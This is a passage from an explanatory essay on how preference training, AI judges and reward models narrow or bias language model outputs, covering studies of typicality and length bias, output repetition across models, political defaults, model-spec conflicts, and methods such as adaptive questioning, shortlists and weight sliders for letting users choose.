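The value 0.57 also can't be used in the formula directly, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, the total is 100 times the average, so the matching α is 0.0057. With β at 0.1, the power is then about 1.06, rather than the 6.7 that 0.57 would give. The bias still isn't harmless, because the odds of 1.42 correspond to a reward gap, and at the same β, training would multiply the more typical response's odds by 1.42¹⁰, or about 33.

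In four more preference datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one in 51.6 to 61.7 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model, compared with 50 percent by chance. This evidence is weaker because the comparison doesn't control for correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people labelled one of the datasets.

The nearest later test, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), looked at AI judges. It followed two families of small open models through training, using the model from each stage both to write short stories and to judge pairs of them. The trained models' stories were more predictable than the base models', by 7 to 9 percent per token in one family and 24 to 25 percent in the other, as measured by a model from outside the family. But when they had to choose the better of two stories, the trained models were hardly more likely than the base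 models to pick the more predictable one. The best estimate of the increase was under one percentage point for every trained model, though the data couldn't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

The judges were models, so the experiment doesn't show whether α is right for people. It does show that the writers' answers became more predictable to the outside model almost entirely while the writers were learning to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites research in which the training stage with the largest loss of diversity differed between model families. Typicality bias is therefore probably one of several causes of the narrowing, and may matter little in some models.

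### Length, order and scrambled stories

Length can sway a comparison too, and it is hard to separate from quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) created outputs at different levels of quality and asked people to choose between them. People picked the output designed to be better 66.9 percent of the time, but it was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the comparisons, so their choices might have reflected either quality or length. Some annotators judged new versions of the pairs with the lengths reversed, but this didn't separate the two effects, because rewriting a text to a different length can change its quality.

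AI judges can be worse in this respect. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) looked at pairs that people had rated as ties but an AI judge had not. The judge chose the longer response in 68.7 percent of these pairs, with rates from 53.6 percent in Yoruba to 79.4 percent in Spanish. The judges also favoured the first response in every language tested. These results suggest that comparisons can retain much of the bias towards long answers that affects single scores, although UniCreative's developers expect comparisons to reduce it.

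Training can turn a slight bias into a strong one, just as it enlarges a small majority. If raters chose the longer of two equally good answers 55 percent of the time, a model trained with β at 0.1 would give the longer one 88 percent of the time. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), earlier research found that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data.

A judge's choice also depends on the question it is asked. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested their judges by pairing each story in a set with a version that had the same words in random order. All the judges passed when asked which text was better. When asked which was more creative, every trained judge failed, and one chose the scrambled version 87 percent of the time.

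In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), models learned creative writing from an AI judge's choices between pairs of texts, and their styles converged under both ways of running the judge. Replacing right-or-wrong grades with comparisons therefore doesn't by itself preserve variety, though the result can't show which of these biases caused the convergence.

### Experts comparing professional work

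Graders can also use comparison to measure models on work that has no answer key. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, gives models real tasks from a range of occupations. Experts from the relevant industry compare a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested in 2025. Experts judged its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6 percent of cases.

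That figure counts ties as successes for the model, so two equally good workers would both score above 50 percent. If experts called a fifth of the pairs ties and split the rest evenly, each worker would score 60 percent. The model was therefore further behind than it appears from that figure.

Each expert also had to combine accuracy, presentation and everything else into one verdict, and the percentage doesn't show how much weight each received. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, including document formatting. An accountant who cares mostly about the totals might rank the models differently from one who has to show the spreadsheet to a client. The experts may also have recognised some of the models, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

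Expert time is expensive, so later studies have used AI judges on the same kind of task. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three AI judges agreed with one another on 72.3 to 77.2 percent of comparisons. The main judge agreed with human experts on whether a model had at least tied with the professional in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 71.9 percent. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower. *Joules-to-GDP* then credits a model with the full value of a task for a win or a tie and nothing for a loss, so the comparison becomes another right-or-wrong grade that doesn't record how narrow a loss was.

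Another version, GDPval-AA, has an AI judge compare two models' submissions and turns the results into *Elo ratings*, the system used in chess. These are Bradley–Terry scores in different units. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning a comparison. *WorkFactory* (2026) gives ratings for several small open models, including 1612 for WorkPilot-27B and 975 for Qwen3.6-27B. The gap implies that the judge would choose WorkPilot-27B's work about 97 percent of the time. Like any Bradley–Terry score, a rating measures how often a model wins, not whether a client could use its work.

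### Preference models that record disagreement

One way to address these problems is to give each output a range of possible scores instead of a single score, as Siththaranjan and colleagues propose with *distributional* preference models. In one version, the model estimates an average score and a spread for each output. The spread is narrow for a poem that everyone finds fairly good and wide for one that people either love or hate.

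They tested the idea on a set of comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters had judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The researchers used another model to relabel half the data, so that the request no longer revealed the criterion, and trained preference models without labels showing which criterion applied. The distributional models detected the mixture. In one version, the outputs accounted for 53 percent of the variation in scores on the mixed data, compared with 89 and 77 percent when only one criterion was used.

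The researchers then used 187 pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary preference model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25.1 percent of the pairs. A distributional model that ranked answers by the very bottom of their range did so in only 13.4 percent, and it judged helpfulness on ordinary requests nearly as accurately. When the same model ranked answers by their average, it scored the harmful answer higher in 32.1 percent of the pairs, so the improvement came from the researchers' choice to rank by the bottom of the range.

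That rule makes sense for dangerous requests, but for poems it would favour one that nobody hates over one that most people love. The distributions also depend partly on assumptions about their shape, because people's choices alone don't show how strongly they feel. Even an accurate distribution can show that readers are split without showing which side the person asking is on.

### Models for each group or person

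Developers could instead learn separate preferences for each group or person. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer rhymed poems, 40 percent prefer unrhymed ones, and everyone chooses the kind they prefer nine times in ten. A model that sees one earlier choice by each user and writes the same kind of poem next time will suit 90 percent of users, while a model that always writes rhymed poems would suit 60 percent.

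This gain depends on people's tastes being stable and on the model applying them to the right requests. Someone who chose a rhymed poem for a child's birthday may want an unrhymed one for a funeral. One choice may also be a poor guide to taste if people often change their minds within three days. Group models need less data from each person, but somebody has to define the groups, and a group can be as divided as the whole population. People also may not always want a tailored answer. Memory-Aware Reward Modeling, which studies how a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, avoided telling participants that a more personal answer was better.

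Personal models also can't settle a choice that affects everyone, such as what to build on the car park.

### Learning the range of answers people give

A developer who wants a model to reflect a population can skip the comparisons and train it to imitate a sample of that population's answers. Skobelev and colleagues tested this with four small models on three large surveys, measuring how often two answers to the same question matched. Before training, answers from three of the models matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human answers did, going by each model's median. After training on enough examples, all four models came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models' solutions were more varied than the human ones at first and others' were less varied, and training moved both towards the human level.

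These results count against the view that language models inevitably repeat themselves. Skobelev and colleagues add that the effects of preference training, including the Borda count and typicality bias, persist however much preference data developers collect. More data makes the estimate of the reward more accurate, but the reward is still higher for familiar outputs.

Imitation is the right target for simulating a survey. For a person who wants one poem, it has the same drawback as setting β to 1, because a model that reproduces the population's 60–40 split still samples from it regardless of who is asking.

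### Whether a changeable majority default is fair

Perhaps poems need none of this. A model has to write something, the majority's choice pleases the most people, and anyone who dislikes it can ask for something else. For example, a reader who wants an unrhymed poem about a storm can say so in a few words.

This argument is strong if the alternative survives training, and some evidence suggests it does. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses with a probability for each. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, without further training. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers at once, without probabilities, worked about as well. Users can therefore get much of what the default leaves out by asking for several responses.

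But users have to know that there is something to ask for. A low-income student who has never heard of the Pell Grant can't tell the chatbot to mention it. She will get the answer that most other users would prefer, and nothing in it will suggest that a different one existed. The argument also assumes that the person who receives the output is the one it affects. If a council accepts a model's default plan for a car park, the neighbours can't change it by typing another request.

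## The choices models make when a request leaves them open

Someone who dislikes one model's default poem can try another model, but this helps only if the other model has a different default. To test whether defaults differ between models, researchers have repeatedly sent the same open-ended requests to many models.

### How alike the outputs are

Much of the evidence on writing comes from Infinity-Chat, a dataset of real queries that Jiang and colleagues compiled. They started with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and kept 37,426 harmless English queries of 15 to 200 characters that users had sent to GPT-4 models. GPT-4o then judged whether each query asked for anything meaningful, whether it was only a greeting, and whether it had one good answer or several. It also reworded unclear queries. This left 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones. The 200-character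 limit, roughly 35 words, excludes most detailed briefs, so open-ended requests may be less common in ordinary use than these figures suggest.

GPT-4o also labelled the open-ended queries by type, and a query could have several labels. It labelled 58.0 percent as creative writing and 15.2 percent as brainstorming. Human annotators agreed with 74.7 percent of the labels.

To check that the queries were open-ended, the researchers had 86 people judge a sample of 100, with three people on each query. For 89 of the queries, a majority of the three said the query was open-ended. The judges agreed less about how many reasonable answers a query had. The most common reply, at 34.7 percent, was "more than 20", but 18.7 percent of replies were "fewer than three". For one query, one person said fewer than three and the other two said more than 20.

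Jiang and colleagues measured repetition with an *embedding model*, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. If *a* and *b* are the lists for two poems, their *cosine similarity* is

(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Each of 25 models answered 100 queries 50 times. In 79 percent of cases, one model's answers to one query had an average similarity above 0.8. When the researchers paired answers at random from the whole pool, so that nearly all pairs answered different queries, similarity was only 0.1 to 0.2.

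Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, which is less surprising because they belong to the same family.

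Queries with more possible answers didn't get much more varied responses. Across 42 models, the average similarity between responses was 0.800 for queries that at least one judge rated as having more than 20 reasonable answers, and 0.837 for the rest.

### One dominant metaphor and many rare ones

Jiang and colleagues call this repetition the "Artificial Hivemind". In their best-known example, they asked models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the answers on a two-dimensional graph and originally described them as forming just two clusters, one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver".

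Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated this experiment with 15 newer models and 12 topics. A two-dimensional graph can be misleading, because in their data it captured only 25 to 41 percent of the variation between answers. They therefore had another model, Claude Fable 5, read 750 answers about time and record what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4 percent, a pickpocket in 16.4 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent. Dozens of other comparisons were rarer. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some answers offered several metaphors.

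The original team also shared 2,150 answers from 43 of its own models. A river appeared in 90.2 percent of these, a thief in 4.5 percent and weaving in only 3.3 percent. The two-cluster description is therefore wrong for both sets of answers. Correcting it makes the repetition look worse in one respect, because a single metaphor dominates. Among the 617 newer answers that gave only one metaphor for time, 85.1 percent used a river.

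However, time was an unusually repetitive topic. By the original paper's measure of similarity among a single model's outputs, it was the least varied of the twelve topics, which also included love, food and the internet.

### What counts as too similar

In their re-analysis, Schaeffer and colleagues also question the similarity threshold. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor express different ideas, but both are short English sentences about time, so their embeddings will be fairly similar. The researchers measured the similarity between answers to the same query that expressed different ideas. To identify different ideas, they had Claude Fable 5 label the answers to 15 queries, and they grouped the answers to 50 queries by their embeddings. With the labels, the median similarity was 0.70 and 20 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8; with the groups, the figures were 0.72 and 32 percent.

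Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with *min-p*, a sampling method designed to increase variety. That is still two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Answers therefore do repeat ideas, but comparing them with answers to unrelated queries greatly exaggerated the repetition.

For each query, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers out of 1,250 from 25 models and found that they came from about eight different models on average. That number would be one if every model wrote in its own distinct way, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Eight is well below 22, but this measurement is also hard to interpret because nobody knows what the number would be for 25 human writers.

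None of these measurements has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so many pupils in a class of thirty might choose that metaphor even without chatbots. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three queries but stopped because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

### Whether rewording the request helps

Jiang and colleagues concluded from the min-p result that developers would need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p may not work, because the human ratings its inventors collected show no gain in variety over ordinary sampling. They tried rewording the request instead. In one version, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in another, they told it to work out what most models would write and then do something else.

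All five new wordings made the answers more varied by most of the embedding measures. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the answers that could be classified to 34 or 35 percent. But the number of distinct ideas, with rare ones given little weight, rose only from about 3.3 to 4, which could easily be chance. The labelling model also failed to identify a single idea in 39 to 45 percent of the answers to these wordings, compared with 20 percent before. Nobody checked whether the new metaphors were good. The experiment does show that a user, or a company that adds hidden instructions, can weaken the default without retraining the model.

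The current version of the Infinity-Chat paper makes more cautious claims than the original. It describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" of the time metaphors, although the main text still mentions two visual clusters. It also says that answers to unrelated queries are not a matched baseline, and it presents training as "another crucial component" of a solution, alongside changes to sampling.

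After these corrections, the evidence still shows that models repeat themselves a great deal, that one idea can dominate across models from several companies, and that both problems persist in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.805 within a model in their own sample, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The evidence doesn't show that models are less varied than people. Neither team has established how much of the repetition comes from training on grades rather than from the text models first learn from.

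### Whether graders recognise equally good answers

If developers want a model to keep using both river and thief metaphors, the grader has to give similar marks to equally good ones. Jiang and colleagues tested whether graders do this by comparing scores from 56 language models, six preference models and four AI judges with 31,250 human judgements. For each of 50 queries, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people chose between the two answers in each of ten pairs. This produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 choices.

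The scores followed the average human rating less closely when the answers were similar in quality or when the raters disagreed. Preference models gave clearly different scores to answers that people on average liked about equally. Training enlarges such differences. With the weak penalty from the previous section's example, a gap of 0.4 in reward made one poem 58 times as likely as another.

However, part of the decline would occur with any grader. Suppose a grader can reliably tell a terrible poem from a good one. If the researchers remove the terrible poems, the remaining differences in human ratings are small and due more to chance, so the correlation falls even though the grader is no less accurate. Disagreement among raters also lowers the correlation. If half of 25 raters give a poem 1 and half give it 5, the margin of error on the average is about four times as large as when half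 give it 3 and half give it 4. A grader can't closely match an average that would change noticeably with another 25 raters. The results are therefore good evidence that automatic scores are unreliable for choosing between close answers, but weaker evidence that the graders have particular trouble with disagreement.

### Thirty everyday tasks

Repetition matters differently when the output is a decision. Someone who asks an assistant to buy fruit needs only one basket, but the assistant still has to weigh price against other things. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave 30 such tasks to 100 people in the United States and to six models, which each did every task 100 times. They collected the main data in August and September 2024, so the results describe an earlier generation of models and may not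 hold for current ones.

| Choice | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a fruit basket for $50 at a farmers' market instead of $45 at a chain store | 76% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100%; the other five 5% or less |
| Buy a battery for $15.00 from a shop that doesn't sell customer data instead of $12.50 from one that does | 70% | All six 100% |
| Choose the flight with the lowest emissions, at a higher price | 28% | From 0% to about 50% |
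| Recommend English as the next language for a Spanish speaker | 56% | All six 0% |
| Keep the Pittsburgh slang when correcting the grammar of a note | 76% | Three models 70% to 100%; the others 6% or less |
| Average restaurant tip | 19.1% | From 9.0% (GPT-3.5) to 18.9% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

On 21 of the 30 tasks, all six models differed from the people by more than chance would readily explain. The models also differed from one another on 27 tasks, so this study found much less agreement between models than Infinity-Chat did. Some of the differences affect third parties. On an $80 bill, GPT-3.5's average tip would be $7.20 and the people's would be $15.28, so the waiter would receive about $8 less from GPT-3.5.

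A model that buys the cheaper fruit may not value thrift. In multiple-choice tasks, changing the order of the options substantially changed all six models' choices, although no order made those choices resemble people's. Rewording the prompts usually made little difference. Telling the models that they were in the United States raised their tips slightly, but not to the customary 20 percent. Telling them that they were in Japan, where tipping is considered rude, lowered their tips only slightly.

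The human figures have problems too. Participants weren't spending their own money and could probably tell that many tasks had an ethical side, so some may have chosen the farmers' market more readily than they would in real life. They were also all online workers living in the United States, so their choices may not represent those of other people.

### Alike, one-sided or unsuitable

Three findings about defaults are easy to confuse: that outputs are alike, that they lean one way, and that they differ from what the user would choose. Suppose 100 councils each ask two models what to build on a car park. After thinking it over, 70 would choose flats and 30 a park.

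| How the two models behave | How often their plans match | Share of plans that are flats | Plans that the council would have chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always propose flats | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| One always proposes flats, the other always a park | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Each tosses its own coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both find out what each council wants | 100% | 70% | 100% |

The two models in the last row always agree and propose flats more often than parks, yet every council gets the plan it would have chosen. The models that choose by coin toss favour neither option, but they give half the councils a plan those councils would not have chosen. High similarity between models is therefore not a fault in itself, and a balanced set of outputs can still suit people badly.

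In the farmers' market task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought from the market, so its choices differed significantly from those of the 100 people. Yet its choice suited the 76 who also chose the market, and no other fixed choice would have suited more. A model that chose the market at random 76 percent of the time would match the people's proportions and pass the significance test, but it would suit only about 64 percent of them, just as the model that copied the raters' 60–40 split over the sea poems suited fewer people. The five models that nearly always chose the chain store suited only about a quarter of the participants, far fewer than either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the random model.

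Arunasalam and colleagues argue that an assistant should find out whether its own user would buy the greener product, rather than buy it 60 percent of the time because 60 percent of people would. The models in the study hardly ever tried to find out. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes asked a question, either about the size of the tip or about the user's interest in certain shares.

The metaphor experiments measured only how similar the responses were to each other. Someone who wants a line for a birthday card may be delighted with a river metaphor, and nobody asked the WildChat users whether they would have preferred one about a thief.

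### Writing about political issues

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) measures all three properties on the same kind of request. The researchers took 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about", from real conversations and combined them with 212 political issues, such as AI regulation. Most earlier tests used multiple-choice surveys, which few users ask models to answer. In November 2024, the researchers ran 1,000 of the templates on eight models and sampled five responses to each prompt. Another model rated every response on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable. It sometimes confused "entirely" with "mostly" but almost never mistook a favourable text for an unfavourable one.

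The researchers counted a model as having a default position on an issue if at least half of its responses took the same position when the prompt hadn't asked for one. Every model had a default on more than 70 percent of the issues. A default can be neutral, as when a model reliably writes balanced essays, so this figure makes the models sound more partisan than they are. Of GPT-4o-mini's 180 defaults, 69 were neutral, 67 favourable and 44 unfavourable. Some of the unfavourable defaults concerned subjects such as domestic violence, where few people would want balance. The model was usually neutral about the ethics of abortion, but it wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which also divide American voters.

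The models also took very similar positions. On a scale where 0 means that two models take each position equally often and 1 means that their positions never overlap, the largest average difference between any two models was 0.02. The main exceptions concerned Chinese politics. Qwen, a model from a Chinese company, often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China, while the other models were clearly critical.

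Finally, Röttger and colleagues compared the outputs with the opinions of American voters on 20 of the issues, using votes from a website where people volunteer their views. For both the voters and the models' texts, they subtracted the share against each issue from the share in favour, which gives a number between −1 and 1. On average, the models were about 0.3 away from Democratic voters and about 0.8 from Republican voters. They were closer to the Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues.

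These distances can exaggerate how much models and voters disagree. Suppose 60 percent of voters support a policy, which gives them a score of 0.2. A model that writes a mildly favourable essay every time gets a score of 1, so it appears far more extreme than the voters even though most of them also support the policy. The comparison between the parties is more informative, because this effect doesn't explain why the models were closer to one party on most issues. But the comparison covers only 20 issues, and website volunteers may not represent either party well.

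Voters may also want text that doesn't match their own opinions. A Republican who asks for a blog post about carbon emissions might want an argument against regulation, an even-handed summary or a draft of the other side's case. IssueBench shows that the default text would often conflict with that person's politics, but it can't show how often they would have chosen a different text.

The study also tested prompts in which users said what they wanted. GPT-4o-mini usually took the side the prompt took. It wrote favourably on 167 of the 212 issues when the prompt presented them as good, and unfavourably on 197 when the prompt presented them as bad. This supports the argument that people can change a default by asking. But on 77 of the issues presented as good and 86 of those presented as bad, most responses also mentioned the other side without being asked. The stronger a model's default on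 an issue, the harder it was to get a text arguing the opposite.

### When two values conflict

Many requests for policy or business advice have no neutral answer. One example asks about charging different prices in regions with different incomes, where a reply has to give some weight to fairness and some to the market. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, created hundreds of thousands of such requests. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied typicality bias.) They proceeded as follows:

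1. They drew pairs of values at random from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty".
2. A model wrote a request that forced a trade-off between the two values, along with versions in which the user already favoured one of them.
3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered in free text.
4. For each value, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). The researchers then matched each real answer to this range automatically.

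The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever value divided the models more. For example, if six answers score 6 and six score 3, the disagreement is 1.5, which was their threshold. Of about 300,000 requests, over 220,000 produced a significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 divided most of them.

The stress test used different kinds of requests from IssueBench, so its results may not contradict IssueBench's. IssueBench's requests named a subject and left the model to decide what to write. The stress test's requests were designed to find conflicts and often came from a user with strong opinions. One was for a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. Another was for a paragraph assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its computing costs, with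 no caveats. Models that take similar positions on carbon emissions can still differ over whether to write that paragraph.

When the models disagreed, Claude models tended to give more weight to ethical responsibility, Gemini to emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to efficiency. On other values, such as social equity, models from the same company were less consistent. A Claude model identified the values in each answer, so the results may be biased in favor of Claude models. The results also compare models only with each other, so they don't show which model users would have chosen. Companies might reasonably pick different models depending on whether they want a blunt reply or a warning.

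OpenAI has published a document, the Model Spec, that sets out how its models should behave. Zhang and colleagues tested five OpenAI models against it, with three AI judges deciding by majority whether each answer complied. All five models failed on 1.1 percent of a random sample of requests and on 5.1 percent of the requests that strongly divided them. The researchers reason that varied answers should make it more likely that at least one complies, so when all of them fail, the rules may conflict. They found such conflicts in some cases, where helping broke a safety rule and refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions. But requests that divide models may also just be harder, which would produce some joint failures even if the rules were consistent.

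According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on how the method of questioning affects the preferences models show, the ranking of outputs depends heavily on annotators' discretion and the training method when principles conflict or leave gaps. Two developers could therefore start from the same written principles and end up with models that have different defaults.

The judges had trouble with the rules as well. Any two of them agreed on 68 to 77 percent of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, they disagreed about which omissions matter, as with the three true summaries of the car park report. A parent wanted a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote a detailed outline that did so. One judge passed it because nothing in it was false, while another failed it because leaving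 out two well-established theories made it inaccurate.

In 17.9 percent of the requests that strongly divided OpenAI's models, the judges passed all five answers. In one of these requests, a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence. Every model rightly refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some also suggested legal ways to stay safe. The answers all got the same grade because they complied with the Model Spec, although a frightened person would have found some much more useful than others.

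## Ways to make the choice openly

The user who asked about self-defence couldn't know that another model would have given more useful advice. Developers can make such choices more visible by having a system ask what the user wants before it answers, show several outputs, let the user adjust a setting, or follow a default they have published.

### Asking the user first

An assistant that asks a few questions before writing one output has to ask the right ones, because people care about only a few of the qualities an answer could have and seldom list them. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about treating lower back pain, where a physiotherapist wants anatomical detail and a patient wants simple instructions.

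Their method, CAPE, starts from complete lists of other people's preferences and learns which ones go together. Suppose half of past users wanted rhymed poems, and 90 percent of those users also wanted short lines, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Before asking anything, the system estimates a 55 percent chance that a new user wants short lines. The answer to a question about rhyme changes this to 90 or 20 percent, so a question about line length may be unnecessary. CAPE picks the question whose answer should reveal the most about the new user's whole list, updates its estimates and repeats. After five questions, it predicts the remaining preferences and passes the list to another model, which writes the answer.

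Bose and colleagues tested this on 100 problems in each of four fields, with 50 simulated users per problem. On average, each user cared about two to four qualities out of 20 to 30. An AI judge scored how well each answer suited the user. The scores run from 0, for an answer written with no information about the user's preferences, to 100, for one written with the complete list.

| Field | No questions, average preferences assumed | Questions learned by GRPO | CAPE |
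|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Competition mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| Social reasoning | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 |

The middle column shows the GRPO model, which learned to ask questions by reinforcement learning. On the mathematics problems, it asked every user the same questions, whatever they answered. When two users gave different answers on those problems, CAPE asked them different next questions 39 percent of the time. On one medical problem, the GRPO model began with the same three questions for eight users who had entirely different preferences. Each user answered four of its five questions by saying they had no strong preference. Training rewarded the model only for the final answer, so it had little way to learn which questions helped.

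Surprisingly, assuming that everyone has average preferences (the first column) did better than the GRPO model's questions in three of the four fields, and CAPE's five questions improved on that assumption by only 4 to 6 points. Choosing questions adaptively, rather than at random, saved about one question. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing what people usually want. A model without that knowledge, told only to ask informative questions, scored between 18 and 31.

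Simulated users don't get bored, contradict themselves or change their minds, so the experiment can't show how many questions a real person would tolerate. The problems also had definite solutions, and users differed only in the explanations they wanted. Bose and colleagues say CAPE doesn't help people form preferences they haven't yet considered, so it would be of little use to a councillor who can't choose between the flats and the mixed plan.

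### Offering a shortlist

A user may find it easier to react to actual plans than to state how much weight she gives each priority. A system could show her three plans and explain what she would give up by choosing each one. Reading three eighty-page plans would take days, so for large outputs the system has to offer outlines first.

Whoever draws up the shortlist can decide the result. Suppose two of the five councillors rank the plans A, C, B, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. If the shortlist contains only A and B, A wins by three votes to two. If it contains C and one other plan, C wins by three votes to two. But if it contains all three and each councillor votes for a single favourite, C loses, with one vote to two each for A and B.

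In a chatbot, the model usually draws up the shortlist, and its training affects which options it puts first. Asking for variety helps, but the model may still offer variations on one option, such as flats, flats with balconies and flats with a roof garden. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of attempts to make models represent differences between people, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out that people cannot select a view that is never among the candidates. They also warn that when a system weights every component equally, splitting one perspective into two increases its influence.

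A published rule for the shortlist would reduce this problem. For example, the system could include the plan with the most homes, the plan with the most green space, and the plan whose lower score on those two measures is highest. Residents could then add a plan the rule missed. Someone would still have to decide to score homes and green space instead of, say, parking.

### Letting the user set the weights

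A slider between two qualities lets users choose without the questions or the reading. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) study MODPO, a method that trains a family of models from one base. Each model has its own weight *w* on helpfulness and 1 − *w* on a second quality, such as brevity.

The training data contain pairs of responses to the same request, with one marked as more helpful. Let *d* be how far training has shifted the log-odds in favour of that response, compared with the base model, and let *m* be its lead on the second quality, which is negative if it is worse. MODPO trains the model by adjusting

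*z* = (β*d* − (1 − *w*)*m*) / *w*,

where β again limits how far the model moves from its base. In the ideal case, *z* ends up equal to the response's lead on helpfulness, *h*. Rearranging gives

β*d* = *wh* + (1 − *w*)*m*,

so the trained model favours one response over another according to a weighted sum of the two leads. The models differ only in a small set of added numbers, called an adapter, which makes it cheap to store many of them. Other methods write the weights into the prompt, so that one model learns to serve them all.

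A slider is useful only if the two qualities conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez tried to predict conflict before training by counting how often the two qualities favoured different responses in the same pair. After training, they checked at which weights the models improved on both qualities.

| Second quality, paired with helpfulness | Who scored the data | Pairs in conflict | Weights at which both improved |
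|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 2.7% | All |
| Coherence | People | 6.7% | All |
| Complexity | People | 20.2% | Two of five |
| Longer answers | People | 22.6% | Only 0.9 |
| Shorter answers | People | 77.4% | None |
| Instruction following | GPT-4 | 16.4% | None |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18.1% | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19.2% | None |

On the data scored by people, the conflict counts were a good guide. A slider between helpfulness and correctness is unnecessary because one model can improve both, but a slider between helpfulness and brevity offers a real choice. The GPT-4 data didn't fit this pattern, because conflict was fairly rare but every model still did worse on the second quality at every weight.

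Much of that apparent conflict probably came from how the models wrote. Some averaged about 970 words per response, and more than 95 percent of their responses contained a repeated phrase. When the researchers discouraged repetition, responses became 59 percent shorter on average and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. The same scoring model judged both versions, so either the answers improved or the scorer simply gives repetitive text lower scores. The study also trained each model only once, from small and fairly old base models. Still, a developer who trusted the first set of scores could have built a slider that needlessly made users choose between helpfulness and truth.

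Sliders can also be inaccurate between the trained settings. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Tsoi and Dönmez tried using the nearest trained model and averaging the adapters of the two models on either side of the chosen setting. Averaging came closer overall, with a mean gap of 1.14 from a model trained at the exact setting, against 1.69 for the nearest model. Neither method was reliable, and averaging missed the helpfulness score badly at a weight of 0.9. Moving the slider could also make answers less safe, so someone has to set its limits.

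For the car park, no setting of a weighted slider favours plan C, which is the fault described earlier. If the base model proposed all four plans equally often, a model trained at equal weights, with the plans' scores as rewards and β at 0.1, would propose C about once in 300 attempts.

A different slider can favour C. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe a family of rules that combine the benefits to different people and let the user set how much inequality matters. If the families waiting for homes get *a* and the neighbours get *b*, the rule scores a plan as

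((*a*^(1 − *k*) + *b*^(1 − *k*)) / 2)^(1/(1 − *k*)).

At *k* = 0 this is the ordinary average, and as *k* grows it approaches the lower of the two benefits. (At *k* = 1, where the formula doesn't work, the rule uses the square root of *ab*.) With homes as the families' benefit and green space as the neighbours', C scores higher than both A and B once *k* passes about 0.4. This is meaningful only if the scores are comparable, and few councillors will have an opinion on whether *k* should be above or below 0.4.

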